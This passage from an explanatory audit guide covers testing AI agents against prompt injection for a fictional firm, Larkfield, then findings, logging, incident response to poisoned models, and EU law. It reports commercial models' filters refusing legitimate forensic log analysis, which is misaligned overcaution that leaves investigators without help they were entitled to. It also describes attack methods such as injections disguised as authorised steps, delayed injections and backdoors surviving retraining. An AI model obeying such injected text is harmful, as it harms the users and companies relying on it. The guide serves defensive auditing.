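The pattern also did not appear with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, which blocks a sensitive tool call if an important detail came from outside text. On AgentDojo, none of the three let through more than 11% of attacks on any type of request. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools for reading when the request named no action, a restriction that also stops the agent from doing some of the work the user wanted.

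Larkfield's auditor should report a separate rate for each type of request. An average over many precise requests could hide a serious weakness if employees mostly tell the assistant to "deal with" their email.

### Testing Progent with an attack made for it

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the language model that writes Progent's rules. To try to get Progent to add a rule permitting the harmful action, their injection described the action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

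This was part of their test with Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that also wrote the rules. They paired the eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal, for a total of 160 pairs, and ran the whole test three times.

| Setting | Pairs | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 72 | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 40 | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
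| Office work | 48 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of the three | – | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. This is encouraging, but the result has several limitations.

We can't judge Progent from the zeros for office work, because the agent resisted those attacks without it. Logs from one task show that the injection reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. If we average only banking and Slack, the three rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

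The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the instruction made it less persuasive to the agent, so it failed before Progent had to block anything. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they gave AutoDojo's attacker the reason each attempt had failed and the scores from the PIGuard classifier. The attacker concentrated on getting past the classifier, its text persuaded the agent less often, and its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%.

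The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks and attacks with settings meant to keep the model's answers consistent. They are little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks. The researchers tried only one style of attack and did not test attacks limited to actions Progent already allowed. Their study has not been peer reviewed.

AutoDojo tests Progent again, with a different model and a better attacker. Its attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases, the highest rate of the five adaptive attacks that Ma and colleagues compared. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that rules on tool calls are harder to get around than classifiers, but they don't justify claiming that Progent stops 97% of attacks.

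Attacks that use only permitted tools are worth testing separately. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a defence that makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, but in 17% of AgentDojo's pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. They also warn that an injection could tell the agent to wait for a later request that needs the right tool. AgentDojo didn't cover sessions with several requests, but Larkfield's auditor can test for a delayed attack by planting an injection in the morning's email and asking the assistant to send a file in the afternoon.

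### Comparing developers' published results

The companies that make the largest models publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Several of these results come from a test of indirect prompt injection run by Gray Swan, a security company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the test's results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

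On the same test, the rates within 15 attempts were 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are comparable because the test and the number of attempts were the same for all three models.

Sol did much better on OpenAI's own test, with an average attack success rate of 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which leaves 0.21%. That figure doesn't show that Astra is ten times safer than Opus 5, which scored 2.0%, because the two percentages count different things.

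| Model and result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, 2.0% | At least one success within 15 attempts, on Gray Swan's test |
| GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% | Successful attacks, averaged over each query to the model, on OpenAI's test |
| Opus 4.5, 8.0% | Individual attacks that succeeded on Anthropic's browser test, with 100 attempts in each environment and no added safeguards |
| Opus 4.5, 1.4% | The same, with Anthropic's improved safeguards |
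| Opus 5, 0% | Successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios |

Anthropic published the two rows for Opus 4.5 together, and they show how much the safeguards around a model can matter. A company that runs the model in its own software may not have those safeguards, so the first figure could be closer to its situation. The browser result for Opus 5, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, comes from Anthropic's tests of its own software.

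Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and bases its prompt-injection test on the same attacker. Astra may therefore do worse against people or programs that attack differently.

Some developers publish much less than others about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the documents for models available in spring 2026. Anthropic had tested four kinds of use and showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no prompt injection result. OpenAI has since dropped its test because recent models score too well for it to distinguish between them.

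These figures can help Larkfield choose a model, as long as it compares results from the same test. They don't apply directly to Larkfield's assistant, which has its own prompt, tools and files.

### What zero successes can mean

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

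1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, an attacker who can send 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past a defence that stops 99% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

The same formula applies when every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 failures therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. For the 129 browser scenarios in which every attack on Opus 5 failed, the limit is about 2.3%, even if we treat the scenarios as a random sample of what an attacker might try.

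The results for repeated attempts show that real attempts aren't independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the next table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan test, so they aren't comparable with those for the later models. The predictions apply the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
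|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions. A likely reason is that some attacker goals are much harder than others. If attacks succeed quickly on a few goals and keep failing on the rest, further attempts add few successes.

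Dependence between attempts can also work against the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed, and once one text works, the attacker can send it to every employee. If a thousand companies use the same model and defence, one good injection may succeed at nearly all of them.

A test that found nothing may also be weaker evidence than its number of attempts suggests. Suppose Larkfield's auditor writes 10 injections and tries each with 30 user tasks, and all 300 attempts fail. If success depends almost entirely on an injection's wording, the test contains closer to 10 independent attempts than 300. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Running the same injections again would increase the number of attempts without adding much evidence.

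More fundamentally, the formula applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Meta-SecAlign's 2% came from a benchmark with hundreds of cases, and a larger sample of the same attacks would probably have given a similar figure. But a larger sample still wouldn't have predicted the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached with a different method.

### What the auditor can claim for Larkfield

A sensible test starts with a fixed set of attacks, because running them takes little effort and any attack that succeeds is a finding. The auditor then runs an automated attacker that revises its text, and finally brings in human testers who know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers this knowledge and making the system easy for them to query. The auditor should run the whole test once with every defence on and again with the software rules off, to find out how much the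 assistant depends on those rules.

Suppose that the people and the automated attacker make 300 attempts between them with every defence on, and that the payroll file never gets out. In nine attempts the model asked to send it, and the software blocked the request each time. The auditor could write:

> In 300 attempts on this version of the assistant, testers who knew its defences and could revise their text did not get the test file to an outside address. The model generated a request to send the forbidden email in nine attempts, and the software blocked all nine.

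The statement should come with the model's version, the tools, the types of user task, the time the testers had and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. A reader can then judge how hard the testers tried and whether the assistant was still useful.

The auditor shouldn't report this result as "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed", because the attempts weren't independent and nobody can randomly sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. The auditor also couldn't call the model immune to prompt injection, since it made the forbidden request nine times.

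The permission test from the previous section can support a stronger claim, that no email can make the assistant send the real payroll file, and this claim doesn't depend on how many injections the testers tried or how well they wrote them. Where Larkfield can't remove the assistant's access to a file, it should assume that the model will eventually follow an injected instruction, and decide whether the remaining controls are good enough when it does.

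## Recording findings, watching for change and responding to compromise

An auditor records each weakness as a finding, in enough detail that someone who never saw the test could check the weakness, repair it and test it again. The auditor starts the finding with the input's row from the inventory, then adds the evidence, a severity, a repair and a retest.

This is a complete finding for Larkfield's coding agent, as it worked before the repairs. The test results are invented, like the company.

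| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | No public issue can make the agent read a publishing credential |
| Verdict | Refuted |
| Input | The title and text of public issues, which anyone with a free account can write |
| Interpreter | The agent's model, and then the shell it calls |
| Reachable asset | The credentials that publish the software Larkfield's customers install |
| Evidence | On a copy of the build server with fake credentials, an outside account filed 20 issues. In three runs the agent ran a command from the issue, which sent the fake credential to a test server. The auditor saved the issues, the logs and the versions of the model, agent and workflow |
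| Severity | Critical, because nothing outside the model stood in the way |
| Immediate action | Switch the agent off and replace every credential it could reach |
| Repair | Run the agent on a temporary machine without credentials, and build releases elsewhere. The head of engineering is responsible, and the agent stays off until the work is done |
| Retest | From a shell on the new machine, try to read credentials, change files used in a release and contact an outside website. Then try the old credentials |
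| Result | Every attempt failed, so the auditor closed the finding |

The retest starts from a shell because the model might refuse the same 20 issues next time. Starting from a shell shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection.

Auditors also need to word evidence carefully. Dubach points out that "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean that an intruder lacked the access to ship one. The intruder at Hugging Face did get write access to source code, according to noze, though a review found no unauthorised changes. A report that gave only the review's result would leave out a serious weakness.

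### Severity and the final verdict

SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* suggests rating a weakness by starting from an action that would do real damage and working back through the barriers meant to stop it. The auditor can then set the severity by counting the barriers that worked when tested, excluding the model's tendency to refuse.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger's input can lead to serious harm, such as a malicious release or the theft of private data, with no tested barrier in between |
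| High | The same harm is possible, but the attacker has to get past one tested barrier or take over a supplier |
| Medium | The harm is limited and easy to undo, or at least two tested barriers prevent serious harm |
| Low | The weakness leads to nothing valuable that the auditor could identify |

The whole system then gets one of these verdicts:

- **Pass:** the evidence supports every important claim, and no critical or high finding is open.
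- **Pass with conditions:** no critical finding is open, but a high finding is, or an important claim is "not established". Each of these needs a limit on the damage that already works, a person responsible and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the verdict becomes a fail.
- **Fail:** a critical finding is open, or an important claim is refuted or "not established" and nothing limits the damage if it is false.

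Good results elsewhere can't offset a critical finding, because an attacker needs only one path.

| Larkfield's system | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, old workflow | Fail | A public issue could reach the publishing credentials |
| Coding agent, new workflow | Pass with conditions | Nobody can show that the old workflow was never exploited, so Larkfield must rebuild the build server and compare recent releases with their source code by a set date |
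| Support assistant | Pass with conditions | The model may have a backdoor, so it gets no tools and no private data |
| Office assistant that can open the payroll file | Pass with conditions | One software rule protects the file, so Larkfield must remove the assistant's access by a set date |

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a hospital might set stricter ones. The company should agree on them before the audit starts, when nobody yet knows which systems would fail.

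### Changes that void a verdict

A verdict applies to the system the auditor tested. Kan and colleagues' study of changed tools showed how quickly an approved component can become a different one, but some of the old evidence can still hold after a change. If the office assistant's account can't open the payroll file, that remains true when Larkfield changes the model, but the results of the 300 injection attempts don't apply to the new model. The auditor should therefore list what the evidence for each claim depends on.

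| Change | What the auditor must check again |
|---|---|
| New model version, fine-tuning or operator's prompt | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour |
| New version of the agent's software | Whether it still enforces its restrictions |
| New tool, or a changed tool description | The inventory, the lethal trifecta and the injection tests |
| New permission or credential | Everything the interpreter can now reach |
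| New data source | Who can write to it, and which programs interpret it |
| Automatic update of a package, plugin or extension | The exact files, before they run |
| New owner of a supplier's account or repository | Provenance, even if the files are the same |
| New kind of request from employees | How much those requests leave to outside text |

Software can catch many of these changes. OWASP recommends saving the checksums of approved model weights and comparing them before each deployment and update. Larkfield can store the approved hashes, versions and permissions in one file and use ordinary code to prevent the agent from starting if any current value differs from the approved one. The agent must not be able to edit that file.

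A rented model is harder to track because its supplier can change it without altering anything on Larkfield's machines. If the supplier offers fixed versions, Larkfield should use one. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests periodically testing live models and comparing the results with expected or earlier ones. A changed answer is a reason to investigate, although a model's answers can also vary without an update.

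A verdict should expire even if nothing changes at Larkfield, because attackers find new methods. A year seems a reasonable limit for the support assistant, and three months for an agent that reads strangers' text and runs commands.

### Logs that lead back to the cause

If the agent's temporary machine tries to contact an unfamiliar address, the firewall's log will show the attempt but not the reason. The logs of the agent's software, the operating system and the login system each contain part of the explanation. The blog post *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026) recommends attaching one shared identifier to all the records of a task. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, already supports this.

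| Record | What to save under the shared identifier |
|---|---|
| Input | Its source, author, time and hash, with an exact copy in restricted storage |
| Model step | The model's version, the inputs in its context and the action it requested |
| Tool call | The tool, a hash of its inputs, and whether a rule or a person allowed it |
| Process | The program that ran, and the program that started it |
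| Network | The destination, the amount of data and whether the firewall allowed it |
| Identity | Which credential the system issued, used or revoked, and what it allowed |

With these records, an investigator can trace the blocked connection back to the program that made it, the tool call that started the program, and the text in the model's context at that moment. Larkfield needs its own copy of the text because an attacker can edit or delete an issue, as happened to the one used against Cline.

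The context may include an issue, a README and an error message, and the log can't show which influenced the model. The investigator can rerun the step in a sandbox, leaving out a different text each time. If the request disappears only when the error message is missing, that message is the likely cause. The model's own explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence, since it may be wrong and the injected text may still be influencing the model.

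Attackers can also target logs. knightmare advises against copying whole prompts, passwords or tokens into them, and suggests recording a hash or a reference instead. Saved inputs need tighter access controls than the other records. All records should go straight to a system that the agent can't change.

How long to keep logs depends on how slowly attacks develop. The LiteLLM master key leaked in May and led to a malicious release in October, by which time logs kept for 30 days would no longer have covered the leak. Larkfield could keep its logs for a year and delete the saved text sooner if it contains personal data.

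To test the logs, the auditor has the agent perform a harmless but unusual action, then gives an employee only the firewall record of it. If the employee can't find the text that led to the action, the claim that Larkfield can trace its agent's actions is false.

### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Large security teams can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few come from attacks that succeed. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its alerts. In its first disclosure, the company said it discovered the July intrusion by correlating several signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry report on the incident, writes for the security training organisation SANS that the early reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes, none of which was serious enough alone to escalate.

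The company's later timeline makes the detection look less successful. According to noze, several security systems produced signals, but the alerts got too low a priority and nobody connected them during the attack. knightmare also says that the tools had linked some of the signals without alerting the engineer on duty. These accounts fit the disclosure if the system found the pattern and people responded late. The intruder entered on a Saturday, and the company cut off access on the Monday.

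Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An auditor can check a similar promise at Larkfield by triggering a high-severity alert with a harmless test on a Sunday and timing the response.

Combining signals helps Larkfield decide which alerts deserve that priority. A coding agent often installs packages, and a blocked connection may be a mistake, but a package installation followed by a first connection to an unapproved website is much more suspicious. Larkfield can also leave a fake publishing credential on the build server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt to do so is a strong warning. Lee recommends such decoys because AI agents can't easily tell them from real credentials.

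### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

According to the summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face's investigators matched the commands in the recovered logs, which the intruder's software had written, with the company's own records from its public interface, the dataset-processing servers and the affected pod. This gave them two separate records of the same events.

The attack software had split much of the intruder's data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the key. An auditor who searches old logs for a password and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that it never leaked.

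Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the full log. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It had started with commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The suppliers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

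The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used an older Claude model for security work because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Lee adds that a procedure for asking a supplier to make an exception is no substitute. A firm of Larkfield's size may not own suitable hardware, but it can arrange access to some through a forensic company and try the model on an old malware sample.

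An attacker's logs could contain an injection, so a model that reads them should work on a copy and have no tools that can change anything or contact the internet. A person should check its main conclusions against the original records. Lee reports that the July logs were full of the attacking agents' commentary and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). A model could easily mistake either for evidence of a separate attack.

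### Responding to a poisoned model, package or plugin

The order of the response matters because a later step can fail if an earlier one is incomplete.

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect every machine that ran the component, stop the agents that use it and block the bad version in the package proxy. Save the disks, memory and logs before changing anything. Removing the component is not enough, since the fake Claude Code extension left scripts running after users uninstalled it.
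2. **Revoke credentials.** From a clean machine, cancel everything the component could have read, including signing keys and active login sessions. If an infected machine is still connected, it can steal the replacements. Then try the old credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials after the July attack, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
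3. **Find every copy.** Search by hash as well as by name, and include anything that somebody made from the component.
4. **Rebuild.** Start from clean system images and reviewed source files instead of trying to remove the malware. Lee says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure this way because its staff couldn't tell leftover benchmark code from real rootkits.
5. **Retest.** Repeat the tests in the original findings, add one for the route this attack took, and reconnect the system only if it passes.

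| Poisoned component | Copies that are easy to miss | What to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Download caches, converted files and fine-tuned versions | Every derived model, from a clean base model |
| Package | Lockfiles, container images, build caches and the package proxy | Every machine that ran it and every release built with it |
| Plugin | Developers' laptops, editor profiles and instruction files the agent edited | The agent's machine, configuration and saved memory |

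A search for the original model's hash won't find converted or fine-tuned versions, so Larkfield has to look those up in its record of how it made each model. Further training on clean data isn't a safe repair, because a backdoor can survive it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped write, also credits replacing credentials in bulk and using fresh system images. Both go much faster if a company has practised them. Once a year, Larkfield could pick a harmless package and time how long it takes to find every copy.

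### What the law requires and what guidance recommends

By December 2026 much of the advice in this field was voluntary, but the EU had begun to enforce deadlines for reporting some attacks.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, 2025 edition | Voluntary | Attention to ten risks, including prompt injection, supply chains, poisoning and excessive permissions |
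| OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications, 2026 edition | Voluntary | Attention to ten risks of agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Voluntary for most private companies | A process for managing risk, and common names for attacks |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents now, and most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
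| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Cybersecurity for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models |

The OWASP lists are useful for finding gaps in an audit, but they don't set a pass mark. A supplier that claims to "comply with the OWASP Top 10" should be able to show a test for each risk. A contract can make voluntary guidance binding between two companies. NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. Drafts change, so an audit report should state which edition of each document the auditor used.

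**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. If Larkfield sells its import tool there, it is a manufacturer and must report vulnerabilities in the tool that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect the tool's security. An incident can be severe if it could have put malicious code into the product, so an intrusion on the build server may qualify even if no compromised release went out.

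The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

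The early warning has to identify a reportable event and the EU countries where the product is available, but it doesn't need a full analysis. Hugging Face's first public notice would have been a good model for the tone, because the company said plainly that it was still finding out whether customers were affected. Depending on the risk, manufacturers must also tell affected users.

Reports go through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says organisations that look after open-source projects will have to use it once their own duties begin. The European Commission says the national response team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries' teams in exceptional cases, which may reassure a company that has to describe a flaw it hasn't fixed. Other duties may apply to the same attack, such as those under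 the EU's NIS2 directive or its data protection law, so Larkfield should decide before an incident who will file each report.

Whether **the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions** apply depends on how a company uses AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use or outputs, including data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An AI assistant that scores job applicants for a recruiter would normally be high-risk, but Larkfield's invoicing support probably isn't. Lawmakers have revised the timetable for high-risk systems, so an auditor has to check the start date in the amended Act.

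Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the largest models, to protect the model and the equipment it runs on. This doesn't make a customer's system secure, because a customer such as Larkfield could rent a model from a developer that meets every duty and still give its agent a publishing credential.
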